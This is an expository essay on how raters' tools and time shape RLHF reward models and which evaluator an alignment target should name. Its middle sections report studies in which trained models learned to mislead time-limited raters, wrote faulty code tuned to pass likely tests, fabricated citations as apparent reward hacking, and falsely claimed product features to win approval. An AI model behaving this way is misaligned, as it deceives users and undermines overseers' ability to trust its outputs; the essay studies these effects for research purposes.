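Unusually fast completion is a poor sign that a worker used a chatbot, though nearly two-thirds of the researchers who had seen AI-written answers treated it as one. In Xu and Malkin's data, suspected chatbot users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 67% of the suspected users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots answered it correctly, so the suspected users had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without much attention.

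AI use is harder to detect in preference labels than in written answers. A rater can paste two responses into a chatbot, ask which is better and click the one it picks. Xu and Malkin's main rule would miss this because the rater never pastes anything back, and the label contains no prose that a researcher could recognise as AI-written. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to find unreliable raters without gold labels, and tests it on real toxicity and preference data with a simulated mixture of good and bad raters.

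The damage depends on how many raters consult a chatbot and how alike their chatbots' preferences are. Suppose honest raters would split evenly between two answers, and everyone who consults a chatbot picks the longer one because the chatbot prefers it. If 8% of raters consult one, the longer answer gets 54% of the votes, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. If 84% do, it gets 92%, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would give it a reward about 2.4 higher than the other answer's, even though people like the two equally.

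Blocking pasted text does not reliably keep people from using AI. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. A polite request did better on Prolific, where none of the 50 participants asked to avoid AI appeared to have used it. The researchers suspected only four of the 50 participants who received no such request, so the difference could be chance, but the request is easy to add.

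## What reward models and trained models learn from equipped raters

When a rater looks up the year the Post Office Savings Bank was founded and finds 1861, the label records only which of two answers the rater chose. The reward model has to predict that choice from the prompt and the answers alone. It can use facts it memorised in earlier training, or features of the text that tend to accompany true claims.

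### A checked verdict and an unchecked text

In the earlier lookup example, raters who could check answer A's figure preferred A to B almost only when the figure was right, which was 69% of the time overall. A reward model that can't tell right figures from wrong ones can learn only that overall rate, so it scores A 0.79 higher than B on every item. If it were trained on unaided labels, it would score A 1 higher. Either way, it scores A higher every time, which is correct only on the 70% of items where the figure is right, so a developer who paid for lookups gets almost the same reward model as one who didn't.

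Lookups help when the reward model already has some of the relevant knowledge. The last row of the table is for a reward model assumed to recognise whether the figure is right on half of the items.

| Share of items on which the better answer comes out ahead | Unaided labels | Labels from raters with a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' own labels | 59% | 99% |
| Reward model that can't judge the figure | 70% | 70% |
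| Reward model that can judge it on half the items | 70% | 85% |

When raters can't look up the figure, their choices don't depend on whether it is right, so the reward model doesn't learn to use the information it already has about the figure. It does learn this from the labels of raters with a lookup, because their choices depend on whether the figure is right.

The chatbot trained on these scores can also lose the benefit of the lookup. Raters who could check the figure preferred a careful chatbot, which gives the figure only when it is right, to one that always gives it. A reward model that adds 0.79 for every figure, right or wrong, scores the chatbot that always gives it higher. The reward model now has the limited view that Lang and colleagues described in raters.

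If a feature of the text correlates with correct figures, the reward model will reward that feature. Suppose answer A includes a citation in 80% of cases where its figure is right and 40% of cases where it is wrong. Raters who look up every figure, and never reward a citation for its own sake, will then prefer A 81% of the time when it has a citation and 43% of the time when it doesn't. The reward model learns that a citation is worth about 1.7 points, and a chatbot can gain those points by adding a citation to a wrong figure.

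In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for this pattern by asking open models at several stages of training 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the raw ones. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It rewarded the number of citations and preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may have caused the fabrication but that the study can't prove it, because the study did not vary the reward during training and models that have learned to follow instructions might invent sources just because someone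 asked for them.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured more directly what text-only reward models miss. They had a language model answer each question twice, once with a relevant document and once from memory, and counted the answer written with the document as better. Four text-only reward models picked that answer between 49% and 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. One of them reached 68% after further training on 27,000 such pairs. A model of the same size that trained on the same pairs and could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical abstracts reached 91%.

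The search tools covered the kinds of collection that supplied the documents, so the searching model could sometimes find the page behind the better answer. The labels also come from how the answers were produced, not from anyone checking them. The text-only model's accuracy rose from about 54% to 68% without any search. It may have learned to use its own knowledge, or it may have learned how an answer sounds when its writer had a document to hand. Either would raise its accuracy on pairs produced in the same way, so the rise doesn't show which it learned.

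### Labels from different toolsets in one pool

A reward model's scores depend on how many raters with and without tools the developer hired. Suppose 73 of 100 unaided raters pick answer A to the teacher's question, but only 27 of 100 raters with calculators do. When their votes are combined, A gets half of them, and the reward model scores the two answers equally even though each group has a clear preference. If unaided raters supply 80% of the labels instead, A gets 64% of the votes and its score is 0.57 higher than the other answer's.

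Pooling can also produce a preference that neither group expressed. Suppose unaided raters compare only A with B and prefer A by 1, while raters with calculators compare only B with a third answer, C, and prefer B by 0.5. The reward model adds these margins and predicts that A will beat C 82% of the time. But raters with calculators would prefer B to A by 1 if they compared them, so they would prefer C to A, and A would win only 38% of the time.

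If raters with one toolset score every answer harshly, a developer can estimate their harshness and raise their scores to compensate. This correction doesn't help with comparisons, because the harshness applies to both answers and cancels out. The reward model would instead need the toolset as an input to learn one score for answer A among unaided raters and another among raters with calculators. The developer would then have to choose which score to train the chatbot on.

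Public preference data comes from many such pools. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 sources for Skywork AI's reward models. They had human and AI annotators compare answers instead of scoring each one separately, because they thought it impractical to hold both groups to a shared standard. Comparisons remove differences in how harshly annotators score, but not differences in what each annotator could check.

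In an experiment with an early version of this collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave a reward model no better than the one trained on a small seed set. Conflicting toolsets, careless raters or poor AI labels could each produce that result. Liu and colleagues therefore filtered the data. In the large automatic stage, one filter kept a pair if its label matched the prediction of a reward model trained only on human-verified labels and the pair passed a second automatic check. The raters who verified those labels had search engines, but the reward model that replaced them at this stage had only the text. What a rater found on the web for one pair therefore affected millions of others through that model's predictions.

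### What the Skywork comparison measured

Liu and colleagues also tested how much raters' working conditions matter by having the same annotators label three sets of comparisons, each under different conditions but with a similar mix of tasks. For each set, they trained a reward model on the seed data plus that set and averaged the model's scores on standard benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain over seed data |
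|---|---|---|
| Seed data only, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes and guidelines for each item | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The notes gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from a good answer. The full protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and to ask a language model to run any code whose correctness mattered. They could also consult leading chatbots and specialised models, but had to make the decision themselves.

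Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on each of the three sets, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain annotation is therefore too small to interpret, and the further 0.7-point gain from the notes is barely larger than that difference. The last step added 2.1 points, which is harder to attribute to differences between the sets.

That step gave annotators search, AI advice, a way to run code and stricter rules for each type of task, and checking probably took them longer. Any one of these changes could account for most of the gain. Search might have helped with facts and done nothing for code, or the rules might have made annotators more careful whatever tools they used. Separating these effects would require more groups, such as one with the rules but no tools and one with only search. Filtering data with AI annotators alone added only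 0.1 points, which is some evidence that AI judgments alone were not enough to produce the gain.

The benchmarks also limit the conclusion because they define the better answer differently. Some use questions with a verifiable solution, and one tests whether a reward model can ignore style. Another, PPE Preference, counts whichever answer people preferred as better. If raters' fact-checking makes a reward model disagree with people who didn't check, its score should rise on the verifiable questions and could fall on PPE Preference, but the average score can't show whether this happened.

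Better-equipped raters seem to have improved reward models, even though the finished models read only text. The table of hypothetical reward models above suggests that this is possible because checked labels can teach a model to use facts it has already stored. A reward model still can't work through a program it hasn't seen before. Results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, loosely fit this explanation. On knowledge questions, Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.6%, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 67.5%. On coding questions, Skywork's model scored 78.6% and o3-mini scored 100%.

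### Training a model against raters with little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on what a model learns from inaccurate feedback. They trained language models on two tasks and had people judge the output before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story from the QuALITY test and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write test cases and run it. Neither group had time to check everything, because three minutes is too short to read a QuALITY story and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

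These people did not supply the training signal. For the reading task, the team used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

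| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in outputs raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their output more often. The paper reports increases in false positives of 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. Relative to their starting values, both rates rose by about 60%.

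The programming result shows that training can make a rater's tool less effective. Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, faulty programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, although the model had no access to those tests. The reward had in effect trained the model to handle the inputs raters were likely to test. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely more on running them. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

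### The dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question the reading results. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model had received the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The software also cut the stories given to the model in training to a few hundred tokens each, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. In their reproduction, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

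This is an extreme case of the information mismatch. The raters whose judgments trained the specific reward model hadn't read the whole story either, but they had other aids for testing an argument. The reward model was trained on their verdicts without access to those aids.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the story, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the decline they had reproduced with the original code depended on more than the missing story.

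*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that makes the same critique, includes a reply from the original team. They said they had withheld the story from the specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article, and that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. The critics object that the original paper mentions none of this and presents its set-up as ordinary practice.

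The reply describes a real situation, but a rater with three minutes can still search the story for a name or a quotation, and a reward model without the story can't. The experiment therefore imitated a rater with less information than the raters it later tested. Real readers did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and that result stands because the critics didn't repeat that part of the experiment. But the criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training would produce such models. The programming result is better supported because its reward came from running the code, but the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

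Both sides accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how much that incentive would affect a model if the training process were well built.

### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also judge an answer after learning what came of it. *RLHS* studies advice that people act on. For example, a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the shopper can't. After the conversation, the shopper buys one or leaves. The shopper would ordinarily rate the chatbot at that point, but with hindsight feedback, a simulation first reveals whether the purchase met the requirement.

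The simulated outcome depends on the product's features, not on how the chatbot describes them. If a chatbot falsely promises 8K resolution, it can raise a shopper's hopes, but the promise doesn't change the simulated outcome, so it doesn't increase the chatbot's reward. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's answer doesn't influence it.

The researchers used a language model to play both the shoppers and the raters during training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked. Then 200 people used chatbots trained each way. In the table, value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets the requirement.

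| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the ratings in the first row would see no difference between the chatbots. Participants in this study could detect the difference without a search engine when they answered later.

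The shopping chatbot was given the facts, so it could answer honestly once honesty was rewarded. In the reading experiment, however, Wen's model usually lacked the part of the story it needed, so better feedback could not have taught it to answer correctly.

Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate. The consequences of medical or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other factors, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture them. Hindsight also changes what a rating measures. A shopper who rates the conversation may be judging courtesy and clarity, which are worth knowing even if the shopper is disappointed with the television.

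### AI raters with search and code

AI raters can use tools on every item without tiring, and a developer can switch a tool off and rerun the same items. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Arduin Findeis and others add search and code execution to several existing AI raters. The table compares agreement with known correct choices for some of these raters.

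| Task and underlying AI rater | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Hard programming problems, GPT-3.5 | 31% | 71% |

On long factual answers, a detailed prompt that asked the model to write its own answer before comparing the two it was judging raised agreement by 15 points without any tool. Adding search to that prompt raised agreement by only two more points. A developer who tested search only with the simple prompt would have credited it with an 18-point gain.

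On hard programming problems, the AI raters without tools did worse than chance. The correct programs came from the original dataset and the faulty ones from GPT-4, and the raters seem to have preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code overcame that preference. On easy programming tasks, where the raters were already over 97% accurate without tools, the tools lowered agreement by as much as 9%, perhaps because the added steps introduced errors.

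Results for mathematics were mixed. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed, the AI raters with tools scored only about 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. On another mathematics test, the raters with tools did better than that prompt. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 mistakes on tasks outside the tools' intended range. In nine, the rater had picked the wrong tool, for instance by checking facts when the better answer was to refuse an unsafe request. In 18, the rater chose wrongly with or without the tools.

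Giving an AI rater a tool may do little if the rater hasn't learned to use it. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) let two small open models run Python code while comparing answers. On questions with verifiable solutions, one model's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 60.8% and the other's from 65.5% to 65.7%. When the larger model scored answers one at a time, its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 56.7%. After training that rewarded correct verdicts and working code, both models reached about 76% on comparisons. How much a tool helps also seems to depend on how able the rater already is. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained about three points on the same comparisons without special training, and most of the AI judges in BigCodeArena also benefited from seeing a program's output.

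In one example of how the tool helps, a user asked for a letter written in capitals with at least 40 Os. An untrained model without code counted 23 Os in an answer that had 58, rejected it, and picked another that broke the rule on capitals. The trained model wrote a few lines of Python and chose correctly.

Xu and colleagues repeated the training on the same data with code execution switched off, to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and on following precise instructions, while the version without it was slightly better on chat and safety. This pattern is partly a result of the training design, which discouraged using code on questions of safety and general helpfulness.

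### Reward models that look things up

A reward model that can search while it scores an answer doesn't have to predict what an equipped rater would have found. Hu and colleagues built such a model, but it had to learn when to search. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the model mostly stopped searching and guessed. When they rewarded it for choosing the right search tool even if its verdict was wrong, it searched far too much. In the version they kept, the choice of tool is rewarded only when the verdict is also correct.

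A large improvement in judging led to only a small improvement in the trained chatbots. Hu and colleagues used their model to choose between answers in an existing collection, then trained a chatbot on its choices. The chatbot's average score on three tests of knowledge and truthfulness rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when a text-only reward model made the choices. Its score on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, did not improve. Training on choices between two answers can teach a chatbot to prefer true statements among those it might make, but it is a slow way to teach facts the chatbot never learned.

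*RLAR* (2026) describes a system that assembles its tools as needed. For mathematics and programming, a language model writes a checking program, such as one that extracts the final answer or runs code on test cases. For questions of taste or creativity, it searches the public site Hugging Face for a suitable reward model to use as another tool. This matches the checking method to the task but brings back the pooling problem. Each reward model reflects the judgments of its own raters, made with whatever tools they had, so a score of 2 from one model may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another.

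## Which evaluator the target should name

Developers often describe an alignment target as giving the answer the user would prefer. For the teacher who asked about the Post Office Savings Bank, that could mean several things. On first reading, the teacher would prefer answer A because it is friendlier. After ten minutes with a calculator, the same teacher would find that A's sum is wrong and probably switch to B. An economic historian who can program would find the faults in both answers, but might weigh them differently from a teacher. Someone with unlimited time to reflect might decide that the lesson should be about something other than compound interest. If a developer doesn't choose between these judges, the raters' tools and time determine whose preferences the model is trained on.

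### The user before and after checking

Users know best whether an answer was clear, pleasant or too long for them, and a developer who overrules their reaction has to substitute someone else's taste. Their reaction on first reading is also easy to collect. It is a good target for a birthday poem, because no fact about the poem's metre would show that a user was wrong to enjoy it.

But people usually want more from an answer than enjoyment. The economist Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want real success and real affection, and would not settle for an illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference. In his example, Ron's actual preference is for a drug that doesn't work against his type of pneumonia. His informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for the drug that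 does. Harsanyi calls an actual preference mistaken when it conflicts with the informed one, and thinks ethics and welfare economics should use informed preferences.

A chatbot trained on Ron's first reaction would learn to recommend the drug he already believes in. Similarly, the shoppers in the hindsight experiment rated both chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought.

A developer could instead name the user as they would judge after checking the answer. This keeps the user's priorities and removes only errors the user could have found, so few users would object. It suits cases where people act on the answer and bear the consequences themselves, such as a shopping recommendation or a script for their own use. It would suit the teacher too, because only the teacher knows whether the lesson depends more on the date or on the sum.

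Users differ in their tools and skills. If Ron can only search the web, while a nurse with the same question can consult a drug database, this target would allow a worse answer for Ron than for the nurse. Checking can also mislead people, as searching did in the studies of false news by Aslett and colleagues. Training also adapts to the checks people make. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training led the model to write faulty programs that passed the tests raters were likely to write.

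### Correcting a preference with information

Philosophers have tried to define an informed preference precisely enough to say which influences count as information. The best-known attempt is in Richard Brandt's 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information, vividly and at an appropriate time. Brandt excludes influence from prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments.

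By this standard, many rating interfaces do more than inform raters. A quotation that gives 1861 as the bank's opening year would pass Brandt's test, but an AI assistant's verdict of "inaccurate" would fail because it is evaluative and relies on the assistant's prestige. The verdict may well be correct, but a rater who follows it has deferred to the assistant rather than formed an informed preference. The Google DeepMind experiment gives this distinction some practical support, since quotations helped raters without the over-reliance that came with verdicts.

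Sennett objects that Brandt's test approves any desire that information can't change. A compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would count as rational, and Brandt accepted this consequence. Some raters' habits may also resist information. If people still prefer longer answers after learning that the extra length adds nothing, their preference would pass Brandt's test. Harsanyi would exclude some such preferences as "spurious", a category that includes compulsions, as well as tastes that people talk themselves into because of fashion. But deciding which preferences are spurious takes more than information.

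Information can also change people so much that their new preferences no longer suit their old selves. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation fully informed and reasoning without error.

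*Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist choosing between milk and water. Whatever Lonnie believes, water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water. The informed Lonnie is hypothetical, but according to Metapsychology's review *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton holds that facts about the real person determine what the informed version would want.

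Developers should change the question for equipped raters in the same way, and ask which answer they would want someone in the user's position to receive. That answer may differ from the one the raters now prefer themselves. A rater who has spent ten minutes on compound interest now understands it. They may prefer the shorter answer because the explanation has become tedious, but the teacher's pupils still need it.

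Shemmer sees a gap in Railton's account, because the adviser needs some standard for adjusting the advice to the actual person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, since benevolence means promoting the person's well-being, which the account was supposed to define. Shemmer suggests a weaker condition, that someone the actual person reasonably trusts could see the justification for the advice. "The bank's own records give 1861" easily meets this condition, but "Experts prefer the other answer" doesn't until the experts say why.

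### Experts and other people's priorities

Whether a dose of medicine is safe doesn't depend on who reads the answer. For questions like this, the evaluator a developer names should be an expert with full tools and ample time. Ordinary users can't reliably match an expert by searching, as non-experts' attempts at GPQA's science questions showed. Experts should also judge whether a program has security holes that never show on the screen.

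Knowing the facts doesn't make someone an expert on what matters to other people. Harsanyi recalls that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred torment to losing the ability to think clearly. A doctor can tell a patient how much a drug will dull pain and thought, but not how much clear thinking is worth to that patient. Harsanyi would leave this to the patient's considered judgment, and he applies the same rule to drug addicts deciding whether to quit. An expert who labels two answers about pain relief should therefore judge their claims about the drugs, but not which treatment the patient ought to want.

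### A judge with unlimited reflection

Naming an idealised judge is attractive mainly because even experts have limited information and share some of the prejudices of their time. If a developer corrects for users' lack of a calculator, it seems arbitrary to stop at the judgment of an expert who has spent a day on the question. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* defines a view on which something is valuable for a person if, and because, the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. It lists several such processes, including full access to relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, and a long course of argument or negotiation. These could lead to different verdicts, so "unlimited reflection" doesn't yet specify a single judge.

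Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. His argument is about comparing whole lives, which requires the informed self to know what each life is like from the inside. If it lives them one after another, the first may change how it experiences the second. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its judgments at different times may conflict, and it has no way to tell which to trust. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, replies that Sobel requires a judge who never errs. Ordinary moral judgment doesn't meet that standard either, so the idealised judge could be fallible and still be useful.

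In 1995 Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One is that people may not care what their informed selves want. Consider someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would have to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, and might then want her to stop. If she lacks that empathy, she may not care about the advice. The other objection is that a fully informed self may be impossible. Anyone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have no settled personality from which to prefer one.

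Norlin points out that both objections concern knowing everything about one's options. They don't count against more modest standards, such as knowing everything one is capable of knowing. Rosati raises a related worry, that full information ignores the kind of person someone hopes to become. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends even full information against this worry by including personal ideals among a person's motives.

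For most feedback labels, the modest standard is enough, because learning that £2,000 grows to £2,960 doesn't make the teacher a different person. Sobel's and Rosati's objections matter more when a user asks a chatbot whether to have children or join a religious order. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion when the evidence permits but doesn't require conversion. Following that example may be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view.

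An idealised judge is a poor choice for rating individual answers because nobody can collect labels from one. It is more useful for drafting the general principles that raters apply. For example, designers deciding how a chatbot should discuss the treatment of farm animals could ask which of today's opinions would probably survive more argument. They shouldn't expect one answer for every user. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, thought no single kind of life was likely to suit everyone.

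### Hugh consulting Hugh

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a more definite version of the idealised judge. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), which he first posted in 2016, a human called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano also defines a version that developers could build, using a prediction algorithm P:

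HCH_P(Q) = P's prediction of a person's answer to Q after consulting HCH_P

To judge the teacher's two answers, Hugh could ask one copy to look up the bank, another to work out the savings and a third to test the script. Christiano calls HCH the best way he knows to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems.

Christiano described the need for assisted judgment on the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. If assistants could break the argument into pieces a person can check, that person might not have to choose blindly.

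The definition may not pick out a single judge. In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it points out that many patterns of answers could satisfy the definition, some of them strange. If Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by repeating the machine's answer, "yes" and "no" both satisfy it. Limiting the number of levels solves this, because the copies at the bottom have to answer alone.

Errors are harder to deal with. Suppose Hugh splits a question into three, his copies do the same for three more levels, and a mistake on any of the 81 smallest questions makes the final answer wrong. If each of those questions is answered correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the final answer is right only 44% of the time. Asking three independent people each small question and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 98%. But copies of Hugh tend to make the same mistakes, so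 asking more of them may add little. They also find the same bad arguments convincing, so one that convinces a copy at the bottom is likely to convince the copies above it.

Christiano notes that HCH_P can't be more capable than the predictor it uses. He also sees a conflict between safety and ability, since a more guarded Hugh is less likely to lose sight of his own interests but gets less done. Even a perfect version would give only Hugh's considered judgment. That is fine for a question about the year the bank opened, but if Hugh dislikes friendly prose, the developer can't learn from any number of copies of him whether the teacher likes it.

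### Ratings without a preference behind them

All four candidates depend on there being a preference to record or correct. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that there is one behind many ratings. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same political questions months apart, gave essentially random answers. He concluded that these people had "non-attitudes", answers with no opinion behind them. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

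Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a rater had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by likely cause: 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four cases of confusion about the task and one real but unsettled view. One rater scored the same chatbot greeting, a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. The shares describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent, and the sorting involved judgment. A rater may also have scored each greeting against other replies on the screen, which would explain the different scores.

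Whether tools would help depends on why the rater wavered. There is nothing to look up about a greeting, so a developer should leave such items out. But Ghafouri and colleagues also count as a non-attitude a case where one person scored an accurate answer 89 one time and 15 another. The answer was about whether people may bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find. The rater may have believed the answer once and doubted it the next time, and a search could have shown that it was accurate. Expert notes could help in another of their examples, where one person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The requests differed only in technical wording.

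When raters construct their preferences as they rate, a tool can make their labels more consistent without making them more valid. One person scored a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Suppose raters see it each way half the time, for an average score of 70.5. If they first search the web and find mostly criticism of the musician, they might see the reply as evasive 90% of the time. The average would fall to about 57, and the chance that two ratings match would rise from 50% to 82%. The labels would look more reliable, but only because the search results led raters to apply one standard more often.

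More time may be a better remedy for views that are real but unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues think such views may become more stable with deliberation, but they did not test this. Developers could test it by giving one group of raters time to think an item over and another group no such time, having both groups judge the item again a week later, and checking which group's answers change less.

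### How the rater's role limits the tools

The tools a rater should have also depend on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has. When labels are evidence about facts, better tools help as long as raters can use them. When labels are evidence about what a community thinks, Coyne distinguishes people who are good at detecting its views from people who represent it as a sample. A rater who is asked whether most people would find a joke offensive could sensibly consult a poll. But a rater who is part of a sample and consults the poll may report its result as their own opinion.

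When labels extend the designers' judgment, raters should have the same tools as the designers. Suppose designers write gold labels without a search engine and get 30% of them wrong. A rater who looks everything up correctly will agree with those labels only 70% of the time, which is below the 75% that InstructGPT's developers looked for in applicants. Coyne allows an exception where the designers want raters to follow an objective standard. The better-equipped rater then serves the designers best, and they should correct their gold labels.

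When raters have authority, research tools can weaken their claim to represent the public. Research takes effort, and some people drop out. In one of Aslett's experiments, most of those who had to search did. Suppose a panel is evenly split on a political question, and compulsory research drives away 40% of one side and 20% of the other. The remaining panel splits 43 to 57, although nobody has changed their mind. Those who stay may also change their views as they read, and they then represent what the public might think after the same reading rather than what it thinks now.

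Coyne mentions juries as a possible way to combine authority with evidence. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict because juries are randomly selected and their verdicts tend to be correct. Jurors hear the same evidence in court and don't do their own research. A developer could give every member of a representative panel the same briefing and enough paid time to read it, though whoever writes the briefing would gain considerable influence.

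Removing unreliable raters causes a similar problem. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of raters scored content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Demographic and ideological differences explained little of the inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters wouldn't obviously exclude a particular social group. But it would exclude many people with a more lenient view of harm, which is hard to defend if the panel's authority comes from representing everyone.

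### Tools for facts, plain reactions for taste

No single evaluator suits every part of an answer. A natural compromise is to give raters tools and time for the factual parts and record their unaided reactions where the question is what people like. An argument by the philosopher David Enoch, which Sobel (2009) answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supports this division. Enoch argues that charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to improve. By analogy, correcting a preference makes sense only if the preference is supposed to track some independent fact.

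Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has the person cleanse their palate between flavours and varies the order, even though the favourite is simply whichever flavour the person likes most. These steps give the taster an accurate experience of each ice cream. For the same reason, raters shouldn't rush when giving a plain reaction to a chatbot's tone. They should be rested and read both answers to the end, in random order, but they don't need a search engine.

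| Part of the answer | Suitable judge | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and layout | Users like those who will read it | Both answers in full, in random order |
| Medical facts | Specialists | Search, sources and ample time |
| Whether code works and is secure | Programmers | Code execution, tests and a security scanner |
| Whether a program is pleasant to use | Its intended users | The running program |
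| Factual claims in a political answer | Fact-checkers | Search and sources |
| Whether to take a political side | A representative panel | The same briefing for everyone, or none |

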